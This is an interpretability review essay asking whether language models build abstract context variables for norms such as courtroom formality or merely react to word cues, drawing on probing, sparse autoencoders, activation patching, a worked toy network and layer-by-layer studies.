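# Abstract norm representations and word-cue detectors in layered language models: whether the two exclude each other

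## The two explanations and the parts of a layered network

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its style depends heavily on the setting of the prompt. The reply to a request set in a courtroom tends to use full sentences and people's titles and to avoid slang, while the same request in a chat between friends gets a plain reply. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of how context changes model behaviour, measured such shifts with six markers of formal English, including Latinate vocabulary. Formality was highest in a school context and lowest in a vlog.

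The formal reply conforms to a norm, a standard for what conduct or style of output a kind of situation calls for. Researchers explain this conformity in two ways. The model may have an internal state that tracks the fact that the setting is a court, together with some link from courts to formal speech. Or it may have only cue detectors, components that respond to "Your Honor", "plaintiff" or "counsel" whatever the situation, and push the output towards the kind of prose that surrounded those words in the training text.

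Both explanations predict the same reply to an ordinary courtroom prompt, because the words and the situation occur together. Their predictions differ when one changes without the other. For example, a user might write, "The woman who decides today whether I keep my house has put down the file and asked about the missed payments. What do I tell her?" This is still a hearing, but without the usual vocabulary. A cue swap is a change of wording like this one, which leaves the situation, and so the applicable norm, unchanged. A model that represents the situation should stay formal here, and a model that reacts to the words should drift towards plain advice. In the reverse case, the courtroom words appear without a hearing, as in "my roommates call me Your Honor since I judged the chili cook-off, what do I text back". If the model reacts to the words, its reply should be oddly stiff.

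*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses the same crossing to study whether models register that a prompt is a test. Because test prompts usually look like tests, the study varies the purpose (evaluation or ordinary use) independently of the format (rigid template or free-form text). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets similar conditions for calling something inside a model a "reasoning feature". The feature must respond to reasoning but not to other text that merely contains "therefore", and it must remain stable when a paraphrase keeps the logic and changes the vocabulary.

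The predictions are less distinct than they look, though, because the hearing prompt still contains the weak cues "file", "decides" and "missed payments". A defender of the word explanation can always point to these, and much of the dispute is over when that reply is justified.

### Inside the network

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which performs the same kind of computation with its own learned weights. The vector that the model holds at one token after one layer is the hidden state. Layers add to it instead of overwriting it, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain:

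hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + feed-forward output

Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, whatever the early layers recorded about "Honor" can still be present thirty layers later, alongside anything the later layers computed from it, unless one of them cancels it. So a single hidden state can hold both a cue and an abstraction from that cue.

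Attention heads produce the attention output by moving information between tokens. At the current token, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at each earlier token. It then copies over a mixture of the information at those tokens, weighted by how well query and key match. This is how information about "Honor" can reach the end of the prompt, where the reply begins. A feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by learned weights, suppresses weak results, and adds what remains back to the hidden state. This lets it combine information held at that token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of heads that bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" to one position, where a feed-forward block turns the pair into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

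A feature here is a direction in the space of hidden states that researchers treat as a unit of meaning. Models seem to represent many more features than the space has dimensions, so a single neuron rarely corresponds to a single feature. To separate the features, researchers train a much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It encodes a hidden state x as a far longer list of activations, z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and reconstructs x as W_dec z + b_dec, under a constraint that keeps most entries of z at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

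Sparse autoencoders are biased towards finding word cues. Ma and colleagues model the activity behind a behaviour as h = a·v₁ + b·g. Here v₁ is one fixed cue direction, such as a "wait" that recurs in reasoning text, and g varies over k−1 other directions, which represent the many ways of doing the same thing. With a sparsity penalty λ and u = λ√(k−1)/(2b), they prove that the expected energy recovered from the varied part is at most b²·√(2/π)·exp(−u²/2)/u. That bound falls exponentially as k grows, while the cue is comparatively easy to retain. The setting is idealised, but someone using a sparse autoencoder to look for a courtroom feature should probably expect to find "Your Honor" first, whether or not the model also represents courtrooms more abstractly.

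A probe is a simple classifier trained to recover a property, such as court or no court, from hidden states. A linear probe computes w·x + b and classifies by the sign of the result. When it succeeds, the hidden states contain the information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

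Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses a component's activity. The experimenter runs the model on a courtroom prompt and a chat prompt, copies one component's activity from the courtroom run into the chat run, and checks whether the chat reply turns formal. Hu and colleagues caution that the outcome can depend on how the experimenter builds the contrasting input and scores the output. They also note that after researchers disable an attention head, later components can partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the head played no role.

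### Source, invariance and use

The apparent conflict between "it represents the situation" and "it reacts to words" mixes together at least three questions: where a state gets its information, which changes leave it constant, and what later components use it for.

Apart from what training has left in its weights, a model's only input is the tokens, so a state that tracks courtrooms must derive from words under either explanation. Showing that the state depends on "Your Honor" is therefore no evidence against abstraction. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, describes a minimal notion of representation on which a state only has to carry information, so any non-constant function of the input qualifies. By that standard, a hidden state represents the wording and also the court, since courts and court words are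 correlated.

The two explanations do conflict over invariance. A context variable is an internal state that tracks the kind of situation and stays similar when cues are swapped, whereas a detector for "plaintiff" responds to that particular cue. Baker and colleagues say this kind of constancy helps make a state usable. A state with the content "there is a cat" is more useful for later processing if it does not depend on the angle of view, or on whether the cat is visible or only audible. Later processing can then be simpler because it has to respond to only one signal instead of many.

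The explanations can also conflict over how the model uses a state. A state that is active in courtroom contexts might only raise the probability of the word "Honor", or it might shift vocabulary, sentence length and forms of address together, as the norm requires. It begins to look like part of a norm representation only in the second case. A norm representation is a state or structure that links a kind of situation to what is called for in it, and a context variable is only part of that. Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role, since patching can show that a component matters to an answer without showing what the component does. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), for instance, separates three readings of a component that affects a moral verdict: it could respond to moral content, to judgment by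 any norm, or to the word "morally".

Whether a representation is invariant does not determine whether the model uses it, so a single label, "surface" or "semantic", does not always fit. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts features by whether they mainly respond to the input or mainly affect the output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the model's weights to distinguish the input tokens that activate a feature, the output tokens it promotes, and its influence on attention, which may not correspond to any recognisable input or output token. A feature that is active only at "Your Honor" might make the entire reply formal, so it would be a cue detector by its input but closer to a norm by its effect. A probe might also find a stable courtroom state that changes nothing in the reply.

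### Exclusion, construction, or a long list of cues

Much recent work nevertheless uses such labels as if one ruled out the other. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, hypothesise that probes for harmful requests learn "superficial patterns rather than semantic harmfulness". *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) contrasts lexical overlap with semantic content, and counts a failure when a sentence's vector lies closer to a distractor with the same words than to its own paraphrase. *Structured but Silent* (2026) presents the choice as "Abstract Taxonomy or Surface Lexical Shortcuts", and the study of evaluation awareness contrasts a genuine response to context with an artifact of format.

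The two explanations do exclude each other for a single component or probe, because a feature cannot both stay inactive and become active on the chili prompt. In tests of this kind, Ma and colleagues inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning, and 45 to 90 percent of the candidate reasoning features became active across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The rest failed on targeted counterexamples. But these results concern single features and come from a tool that favours cues, according to the paper's own theorem, and Ma and colleagues state that they do not treat lexical patterns and reasoning as opposites. By contrast, on 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes in *Structured but Silent* beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the property. The internal state on those queries therefore held more than a word count could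 supply, but the margin does not show how much more abstract it was.

Later layers may instead build the abstract variable from the outputs of cue detectors, a process called composition. In that case we should expect to find the detectors, because the courtroom variable depends on them. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) describes a similar idea in research on language learning. It covers abstraction theories, exemplar theories in which learners store only instances, and hybrid accounts in which learners build real abstractions from instances. Beckmann and Queloz also argue that sophisticated mechanisms in language models coexist with shallow heuristics.

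Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, looked for such a mixture in six models, using words like "walk" that occur as both noun and verb. They split each word's average hidden state in each class into a part that belongs to the word, a part that belongs to the class, and a remainder specific to that word in that class. The word accounted for 66 to 85 percent of this structure, the class for 4 to 8, and the remainder for 10 to 25. After they removed the word's part and the shared class direction, a probe could still tell noun uses from verb uses with 90 percent accuracy in one large model and 94 in another. General and particular information sat in the same vector and partly along the same directions. Word classes are very different from norms, and the study did not test what the models do with this information, but it does undercut the assumption that a hidden state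 has to be either general or particular. The construction view has its own weakness, since it can absorb almost any result unless it specifies which components do the combining.

The deflationary position is that "abstract" is only a name for a large set of cues. On this view, the courtroom state represents "Your Honor" or "plaintiff" or "the woman who decides" or any of several thousand other phrases, and each paraphrase that the model handles adds an item to the list. An example from Baker and colleagues shows why this position is hard to refute from activity alone. Suppose a brain area for faces responds in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. If carrying information is all that counts, the area represents "face or outlet", and its response to an outlet is not an error. The response becomes an error only if we assume the area has a task, such as identifying other people.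 Likewise, a courtroom state that is active at the chili cook-off could be a false alarm or an accurate detector of courts and jokes about courts.

Simulations by Houghton and Kapatsinski lend this position some support. They programmed learners that were pure memorisers, whose estimate for each verb came only from that verb's own statistics. By the criteria of an earlier study of GPT-2, one such learner appeared to acquire classes of verbs before individual verbs in 85 percent of runs. This is partly because the test for classes compares ranks, while the test for individual verbs requires a difference of fixed size. Even so, a learning curve that looks abstract is weak evidence for an abstract state. Houghton and Kapatsinski also suggest that the line between item-specific and abstract knowledge may be ill-defined in distributed representations, where many units jointly encode each item.

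The list view and the construction view still lead to different predictions. If there are only cues, wording unlike anything in the training text should fail to produce formality, and each cue may have its own path to the output. If the layers construct a variable, different cues should converge on one state, and patching that state should remove much of the influence of all of them at once. Where the cues do converge, the two views are largely compatible, because "set of cues" describes what feeds the state and "variable" describes how the rest of the network uses it.

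## How cue detectors can be combined into a context variable

Suppose a prompt has "Your Honor" in its first sentence and "plaintiff" in its third, and the model is about to write the first word of its reply. If the layers construct a courtroom variable, they have to combine information from both words into one value at the last token. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can do this in four steps.

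The early layers detect the words. When "plaintiff" is a single token, its embedding already works as a detector. Detecting "Your Honor" takes slightly more computation because the model first has to combine the two words, as it does with "Golden Gate" and "Bridge".

Attention then carries the results to the end of the prompt. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a single head works. The head computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j at each token j, mixes these vectors as r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and adds W_O r_i to the hidden state at token i. The weights A_ij determine which tokens the head copies from, while W_V and W_O determine what it copies. Because the A_ij sum to one, the head averages the value vectors instead of summing them. If it spreads its attention evenly over the legal words, it therefore produces much the same output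 for two of them as for five. A model can avoid this by sending different cues through different heads. Heads in the same layer work independently and add their outputs, so each cue can arrive at the last token in its own direction.

Next, a feed-forward block takes a weighted sum along those directions, subtracts a threshold, and adds whatever remains to the hidden state in a new direction, which later layers read. The paper *Talking Heads* describes this kind of channel in two language models, where layers write features into small subspaces of the hidden state for later layers to read.

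The feed-forward step matters because the long list of cues is roughly the right description of a one-layer transformer without it. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model amounts to a table of which word follows which, plus a set of "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier word A changes the odds that C follows the current word B. "Honor" might raise the odds of "respectfully" after "I", and "plaintiff" might do the same, but each would have its own entry in the table.

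### A toy network

Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be 1 if the prompt contains "Your Honor", "plaintiff" and "counsel" respectively, and 0 otherwise. Let q be 1 if the words stand inside a quotation or a piece of fiction. One feed-forward unit computes

z = max(0, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 2q − 1)

and a later layer turns the result into a degree of formality,

y = 0.8z + 0.2c₁.

| Prompt contains | c₁, c₂, c₃ | q | z | y |
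|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your Honor" and "plaintiff" | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| "plaintiff" and "counsel" | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| "Your Honor" only | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| all three, inside a quotation | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| all three, no quotation | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| "plaintiff" and "bailiff" | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold is 1 because a single legal word could appear in a joke about a chili cook-off. One cue therefore leaves z at 0, while any two raise it to 1, so no particular cue is necessary. A later layer that reads only z receives the same value whether the cues were "Your Honor" and "plaintiff" or "plaintiff" and "counsel".

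With three cues, though, z rises to 2, so it is still partly a count. A further unit can cap z at 1 by computing max(0, z − 1) and subtracting it. The quotation weight of 2 also depends on the number of cues, since it is just enough to cancel three. With a fourth detector, four cues inside a quotation would give 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and the reply to a piece of fiction would turn formal. Capping first and applying the exception afterwards, as in max(0, min(1, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ − 1) − q), solves the problem for a list of any length. This takes another layer, and depth helps partly because it lets the exception apply to the context variable "court" instead of to each word that signals a court.

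### The mediated route and the direct route

Replacing "Your Honor" with "counsel" in the first prompt of the table is a cue swap. It lowers y from 1.0 to 0.8 but leaves z at 1. A researcher who measures only the output will therefore be right to report that the model responds to words, as will one who measures only z and reports no change.

Causal mediation analysis separates a cause's direct effect from its indirect effect through an intermediate variable. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) gives the example of a drug that acts directly through its standard mechanism and indirectly by changing whether patients take aspirin. The paper then treats neurons in a language model as the intermediate variable, to find which ones carry gender bias from a prompt such as "The nurse said that" to the continuation.

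In the toy network, z and y are both 0 for a prompt with "plaintiff" alone. Adding "Your Honor" raises formality, y, to 1.0. If an experimenter adds the phrase but holds z at 0, formality rises only to 0.2, which is the direct effect. If the experimenter leaves the phrase out and sets z to 1, as activation patching would, formality rises to 0.8, which is the mediated effect. The two effects add up to the total because y is a simple sum. They may not add up in a network where the cue changes how strongly later layers respond to z.

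The proportions also depend on the rest of the prompt. Adding "Your Honor" to a prompt with no other legal words has a direct effect of 0.2 and no mediated effect, because z stays at 0. How much the model relies on the phrase can therefore be measured only for a given set of prompts. The same direct effect would make the reply to the chili cook-off message slightly stiff, even though the courtroom variable is correctly off.

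It might seem odd for a network to keep a direct route after it has built something better. But the direct route costs very little. If d₁ is the direction for "Your Honor", d_z the direction for the new variable, and so on, the hidden state at the last token is now

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + q·d_q + z·d_z + everything else.

The block added z·d_z and removed nothing. If the directions are perpendicular and of length one, a later layer that reads x along 0.8d_z + 0.2d₁ gets exactly y. Elhage and colleagues did find hints of deletion: some neurons and heads seem to read information and write back its negative. There is also some pressure to delete information, because halfway through a 50-layer model the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions.

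Still, a model will learn to delete the old information only if that information interferes with its predictions. "Your Honor" probably remains useful, because it helps predict how the speaker will address the judge in the next sentence, which z cannot do. By default, then, we should expect both the variable and the cue to affect the output of a network that has built a courtroom variable.

### The precedent in vision networks

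Researchers first described this kind of construction in detail in networks that classify images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, whose neurons, like the toy unit, take a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons and then apply max(0, ·). In a middle-to-late layer they found a neuron that detects cars. Its weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, so it detects an arrangement of parts, which the toy network's z cannot do.

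Their account of dog heads is closer to the problem of cue swaps. Over three layers, InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. It then combines them into neurons that respond to either orientation, rather than detecting a head from any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases", and they add in a note that parts of the head also influence the later detectors by more direct pathways. So this early example had both a mediated and a direct route. However, they had worked out the circuit by reading the weights and had not yet tested their account by editing them.

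*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces how CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, recognises abstract concepts, and tests the traced paths by intervening on them. For example, CLIP recognises an icon for "angry" from elements such as fire and an upset face. Features for colours and shapes contributed most in every layer, but the share of features for objects and abstract concepts grew gradually with depth. Many paths remained perceptual throughout. When the icon contained the written word, the model used a different route, from shapes to text. Adding strong noise to paths that carried half of the traced contribution cut the probability of the correct label roughly sevenfold, while the same noise on randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

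The icon study is arguably the better precedent for courtrooms, because "plaintiff" is only evidence of a court, as fire is only a conventional sign of anger, whereas wheels are parts of a car. Ding and colleagues also checked whether the intermediate concepts were simply the words that accompany the label most often in training captions, and found a correlation of only about 0.07. This counts against the simplest cue explanation, in which the model passes along whatever co-occurs. However, the analysis relies on simplified stand-ins for the model's layers and on feature labels that a language model helped produce.

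### A finite list and a variable that extends

In the last row of the toy table, the network fails to detect the court context. "Bailiff" is as good a sign of a court as "counsel", but it has no connection to z, so "plaintiff" and "bailiff" together count as one cue and leave z at 0. Swapping among the three connected words doesn't change z, but no other word can contribute to it. To cover a new word, someone would have to connect it by hand, or training would have to include enough examples of it.

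Similarity between word vectors can help the context variable generalize to new cues. Suppose a score u·e replaces each yes-or-no detector, where e is the vector of a word in the prompt and u is a direction that legal words share. If "plaintiff" scores 0.9 and "bailiff" 0.8, their sum is 1.7, and subtracting the threshold of 1 gives z = 0.7. "Bailiff" can contribute even if it never preceded a formal reply in training, as long as it appeared often enough, in any kind of text, to get a vector near those of the other legal words.

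This sort of extension introduces its own errors. "Court" and "serve" might each score 0.6 in a message about tennis and raise z slightly, unless an earlier layer has used the neighbouring words to identify the right sense. It also covers only the meanings of single words. In "the woman who decides today whether I keep my house", neither "woman" nor "house" is close to "plaintiff". The model would first have to combine the phrase into something like "a person with authority over the speaker's case" and then treat that result as a cue. A deep network can do this, because the inputs to z can themselves be representations built from several words.

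A shared variable also requires fewer connections. If a thousand phrases can signal a court, and formality has twenty separate effects, on titles, slang, sentence length and so on, then linking every phrase directly to every effect takes 20,000 connections. Linking them through one variable takes 1,020, and a new phrase adds one connection instead of twenty. One could test for such a variable by teaching a model that an invented phrase calls for titles, using examples that show no other effect of formality, and checking whether slang also disappears from its replies. If it does, the phrase has probably gained access to a shared variable, since separate associations would give no reason for the other effects to follow.

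*The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) summarises a similar distinction that the philosopher Kim Sterelny drew for animals. A "detection system" links one signal to one response, as when a gust of air makes a cockroach run. "Robust tracking" uses several signals together. Reed warblers, for example, judge whether an egg is a cuckoo's by its size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and by whether they have recently seen a cuckoo near the nest. "Response breadth" means that the same registered fact can lead to different behaviours. Sterelny says that an animal with both robust tracking and response breadth has a decoupled representation, an internal state that tracks something in the world but whose function is not to control one particular behaviour. By this standard the toy network has tracking but hardly any breadth, since z affects only y.

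### The objection that every variable is a function of cues

A defender of the deflationary position can accept all of this and still reply that z, like everything else in the model, is a function of the words in the prompt.

c₁, z and y all depend on the words, but they respond differently to the same swap. Replacing "Your Honor" with "counsel" changes c₁ from 1 to 0, leaves z unchanged, and lowers y by a fifth. Similarly, whether a whole number is even depends on its digits, but changing any digit except the last has no effect. A researcher who knows only that a variable depends on words can't tell which changes of wording leave it unchanged without testing them.

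On a more careful version of the objection, z is invariant, but only because it means "the first pair of cues, or the second pair, or the third". Philosophers of mind call this the disjunction problem, which became known through Jerry Fodor's 1984 work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. If a mental state means whatever causes it, and a blow to the head can cause the same state that dogs cause, why does the state mean "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head"?

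For the toy network, the careful version is correct. Outside quotations, z is active exactly when the text contains at least one of three pairs of words. With a thousand cues and the same threshold there would be 499,500 pairs, and one could still list them all. But a researcher who had tested half of the pairs could not work out the other half from a list of those tested, whereas the rule "any two legal cues" predicts them. That seems a good reason to prefer the rule, if its predictions hold up.

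Some disjunctions only list unrelated cases. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could find nothing that these had in common. Other neurons respond to dog heads in either orientation, so their cases are views of the same kind of object. Olah and colleagues remark that people lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and a detector of the object itself.

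Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, defends Fred Dretske's 1986 answer to the question of what an internal state is about. A kangaroo rat might recognise rattlesnakes by sight or by sound, with either signal producing the same internal state. The state cannot be about the sight alone or the sound alone, because either can produce it. It could still be about "this sight or that sound". But if the rat can also learn new signs of snakes, such as a smell, and connect them to the same state, the state can't be about any fixed list of signs, because the list keeps changing. The snake is what the signs have in common. Garson grants that only a finite set of stimuli can trigger the state at any given time, but what matters is that the rat has a mechanism for adding more.

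Training can link new cues to a language model's context variable, but it has usually ended by the time anyone studies the model, and the weights are fixed from then on. There may be another mechanism that works within a single conversation. If a user explains that people on their forum call the judge "the Bench Captain", attention can copy information from the explanation to each later use of the name, and the courtroom variable could become active at a phrase that nobody had used before. A model that does this has something like the rat's ability for as long as the conversation lasts, while a model that does not is closer to the toy with a much longer list of cues.

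### When training favours a shared variable

Training may not produce such a variable, even though a network can build one. Sterelny's argument, as Spurrett presents it, suggests that it is more likely to do so when single cues are unreliable. Where a single cue is reliable, an animal does well with a simple detector, which takes few resources to build and run. More elaborate tracking helps when cues mislead, as they do for fireflies whose predators imitate the flashes of a mate. Much of the text about courts has reliable cues, since "Your Honor" rarely appears outside a court or a depiction of one. Jokes, quotations and novels would make a more discriminating variable worth learning.

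Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive exact conditions for a simplified network. They use "abstraction" in a narrow sense that comes from neuroscience. Their example has two properties, shape and colour, but the situation and its wording will do as well. Sort prompts into four groups, by whether the setting is a court or a chat and by whether the wording is stock or plain, and average the hidden states in each group. Subtracting the chat average from the court average gives one direction for stock wording, u_stock, and another for plain wording, u_plain. Abstraction is the cosine of the angle between them:

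α = (u_stock · u_plain) / (‖u_stock‖ ‖u_plain‖)

The difference between court and chat points the same way in both wordings if α is 1, and the two directions are orthogonal if α is 0. A probe trained only on stock wording will therefore misclassify plain prompts at a rate of about Φ(−α‖u_plain‖/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of plain prompts along the probe's direction. With ‖u_plain‖/2σ equal to 2, the error is about 2 percent at α = 1, 16 percent at α = 0.5, and 50 percent, or chance, at α = 0.

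Yang and colleagues then split the differences between the groups into a part that the situation contributes regardless of wording and an interaction, which depends on the particular combination of the two. Call the strength of the interaction divided by that of the shared part ν. For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, abstraction at the end of training is

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

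where ν_x is the ratio in the inputs and ν_y the ratio in the targets, that is, in what the network learns to produce. It follows that abstraction is perfect if either one is free of interaction. Take inputs with ν_x = 1, which have no abstraction of their own, and fairly clean targets with ν_y = 0.04. The formula gives α = 0.67. With nine hidden layers instead of one, the theory gives 0.90 in the last of them, and the values rise steadily from layer to layer. But depth only moves the result closer to the targets. It raises abstraction when the targets are more abstract than the inputs and lowers it when they are less so.

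For a language model, the targets are the words that come next. Training would favour a variable that ignores the wording if text about hearings continued formally however it was worded, but actual text may well differ. Transcripts full of "Your Honor" continue in formal prose, while someone who writes about "the woman who decides whether I keep my house" is more likely to be posting on an advice forum, where the replies are casual. In that case the targets contain the interaction, and a model that turns casual when the stock words disappear has learned its data correctly. Yang and colleagues note that ν_y may not be negligible in next-word prediction, because each target is a sample from a distribution.

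When the targets and inputs are clean enough overall, abstraction rises above its final value during training and then falls, and it peaks higher when the initial weights are smaller. With very small initial weights, abstraction stays close to 1 for so long that the high value would look permanent in any training run of ordinary length. A partly trained model could therefore be more abstract than the finished one.

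The second is that two common families of nonlinearity, including max(0, ·), never increase a positive α and generally reduce it. This is compatible with the toy network, which needs max(0, ·) to require two cues instead of one. The theorem describes the geometry of an entire, infinitely wide layer whose units have random Gaussian inputs, while the toy network uses one unit with well-chosen weights. Networks with max(0, ·) also depend more on their inputs than the linear formula suggests, and clean targets guarantee perfect abstraction only if ν_x is at most 1.

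Yang and colleagues tested the second result on Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, by removing the nonlinearity from the feed-forward block just before the hidden state they measured. Abstraction rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, such as English versus Spanish, but probe accuracy on new cases improved by only about one percentage point. The theory's predictions about depth and initial weights also held in small image networks. The theory covers only two properties at a time, relies on strong symmetry assumptions, and does not yet extend to deep nonlinear networks such as language models.

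Houghton and colleagues' study of words that serve as both noun and verb fits this account less well. The interaction between word and class grew across layers, and an interaction appeared even in networks trained on artificial languages that contained none. The researchers did not measure α, which depends on the interaction relative to the shared part, so the results may be compatible with the account. But the results suggest that real networks add some dependence on particular items that was not in the data.

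Training might also produce several partial variables instead of one. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw an identical picture of a skull, one found by open-ended evolutionary search and the other trained in the ordinary way. The evolved network came close to decomposing the picture cleanly, while the trained one split single concepts into disconnected pieces and tangled them with unrelated ones. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have the same defect. Such a model might have one courtroom detector for transcripts, another for television drama and a third for advice forums. It would handle cue swaps within each kind of text but fail on wording that falls between them. Kumar and colleagues expect the damage to be worst there because examples are scarce.

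Kumar and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis, and the networks they studied, which each draw one picture, are very different from language models. If the hypothesis is right, changing the training objective may help. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a second network, trained to compress and reconstruct the hidden states of the first, and trains the first to make this easy as well as to perform its task. The paper tests this on modular arithmetic because networks sometimes "grok" it, meaning that they memorise examples for a long time and then abruptly begin to solve new ones. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the network's internal complexity typically falls at that point, as it replaces its stored examples with something more compact. In arithmetic the compact rule is also exactly correct, so compression doesn't reduce accuracy. With courtroom language it may, because a single variable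 for all hearings would discard real differences between how transcripts and forum posts continue.

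## What has been observed from early to late layers

Much of the early layer-by-layer probing of language models used BERT, which Google released in 2018. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reviews this work. In one study, the lower layers held the most information about surface features, the middle layers about syntax, and the upper layers about meaning. In another, most properties were easiest to recover from the middle layers, and accuracy dropped sharply in the last layer.

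If later layers build representations of situations from words, words should tend to be detectable in earlier layers than situations, but this order alone doesn't show that they do. Suppose a probe detects the word "plaintiff" at layer 3 and a courtroom setting at layer 15. The courtroom representation may have come from the "plaintiff" detector or from other information at layer 3 that nobody probed. To show composition, researchers have to change the earlier component and check whether the later variable changes with it. Few studies do this, and the most thorough one tests a much simpler variable than a courtroom setting.

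### Assembling a word from its pieces

A model that receives a word as several tokens has to combine them before it can use the information it has stored about the word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token and split each into two. They then compared the hidden state at the second token, near the end of the network, with the one the intact word produces. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" gave nearly the same state, with a cosine similarity of 0.91, but splitting "error" into "err" and "or" gave a similarity of only 0.48.

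These two splits share their second piece, so any difference at that position must come from what attention brings from the first. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output of the model's second layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and the late hidden state moved towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, the patch closed 53 percent of the gap on average, more than patching any other single component. They also tested pairs that share the first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food", which share "fo". For these pairs, patching the attention output closed 1 percent of the gap, while patching the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53 percent.

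So attention sends a signal from the previous token, and the feed-forward block combines it with the token already there. Each design varies one of these inputs while holding the other fixed, so the results are evidence of composition. The signal is also mostly specific to word-building. The same attention patch closed only 6 percent of the gap for ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", against 51 percent for split words on a comparable measure. Three heads accounted for most of the effect. Their output pointed only weakly towards the finished word (a cosine of about 0.05), so the model doesn't represent the whole word until the feed-forward block has combined the two inputs.

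The division of labour is the same as in the toy network, but there is no threshold. When the researchers scaled the feed-forward output up from zero, the match with the intact word improved smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They found the two stages in twelve models from eight families. The process takes between one and ten layers, depending mainly on how a model encodes token position. In longer words, of up to six pieces, the middle pieces serve as relays.

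A courtroom is harder to study this way. Busigin and Pinter could measure success because every split word had an intact version to compare it with, but no single token stands for "a hearing about missed mortgage payments".

### Emotional situations

Studies of whole situations are less complete. The most detailed is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which examines Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Emotions are only an analogue of norms, since fear does not specify what anyone ought to do. But a text can convey an emotional situation, as it can a courtroom, through many different wordings or without ever naming it.

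The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 12 stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, without using the emotion's name or its synonyms. For every layer they averaged the hidden states in the stories about an emotion e, starting at the 50th token, to get m_e. The emotion vector is

v_e = m_e − m̄,

where m̄ is the average over all the emotions. Finally they removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, enough to account for half of its variance. To read off how strongly an emotion is present at some token, they projected the hidden state there onto the emotion's vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

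The test most directly relevant to composition uses a prompt in which a cheerful user reports taking Tylenol and no longer feeling pain, and asks for help getting more. Two versions differ only in one digit, which makes the dose 1000 mg or a life-threatening 8000 mg. At that digit, activation of the "terrified" vector does not differ systematically between the versions in early layers. In later layers, the 8000 mg version activates the vector more, and the difference is largest at the colon just before the assistant's reply.

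Nothing in the prompt expresses fear, and the digit 8 is no more frightening by itself than the digit 1. The late state therefore seems to depend on the digit together with the drug and the unit, which is good evidence that the model combined them somewhere between the early and late layers. The experiment shows the result of this combination and roughly the depth at which it appears, but Sofroniew and colleagues did not trace which heads and feed-forward blocks produced it. A useful control would be a sentence in which 8000 of something is harmless.

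Negation shows a similar pattern. In the early layers, activation at the emotion word is much the same whether the user says they feel the emotion or says they do *not* feel it. By the late layers, it has dropped to near zero for the negated version but stays high for the other. However, at the last word of the user's statement, the early layers already distinguish the two.

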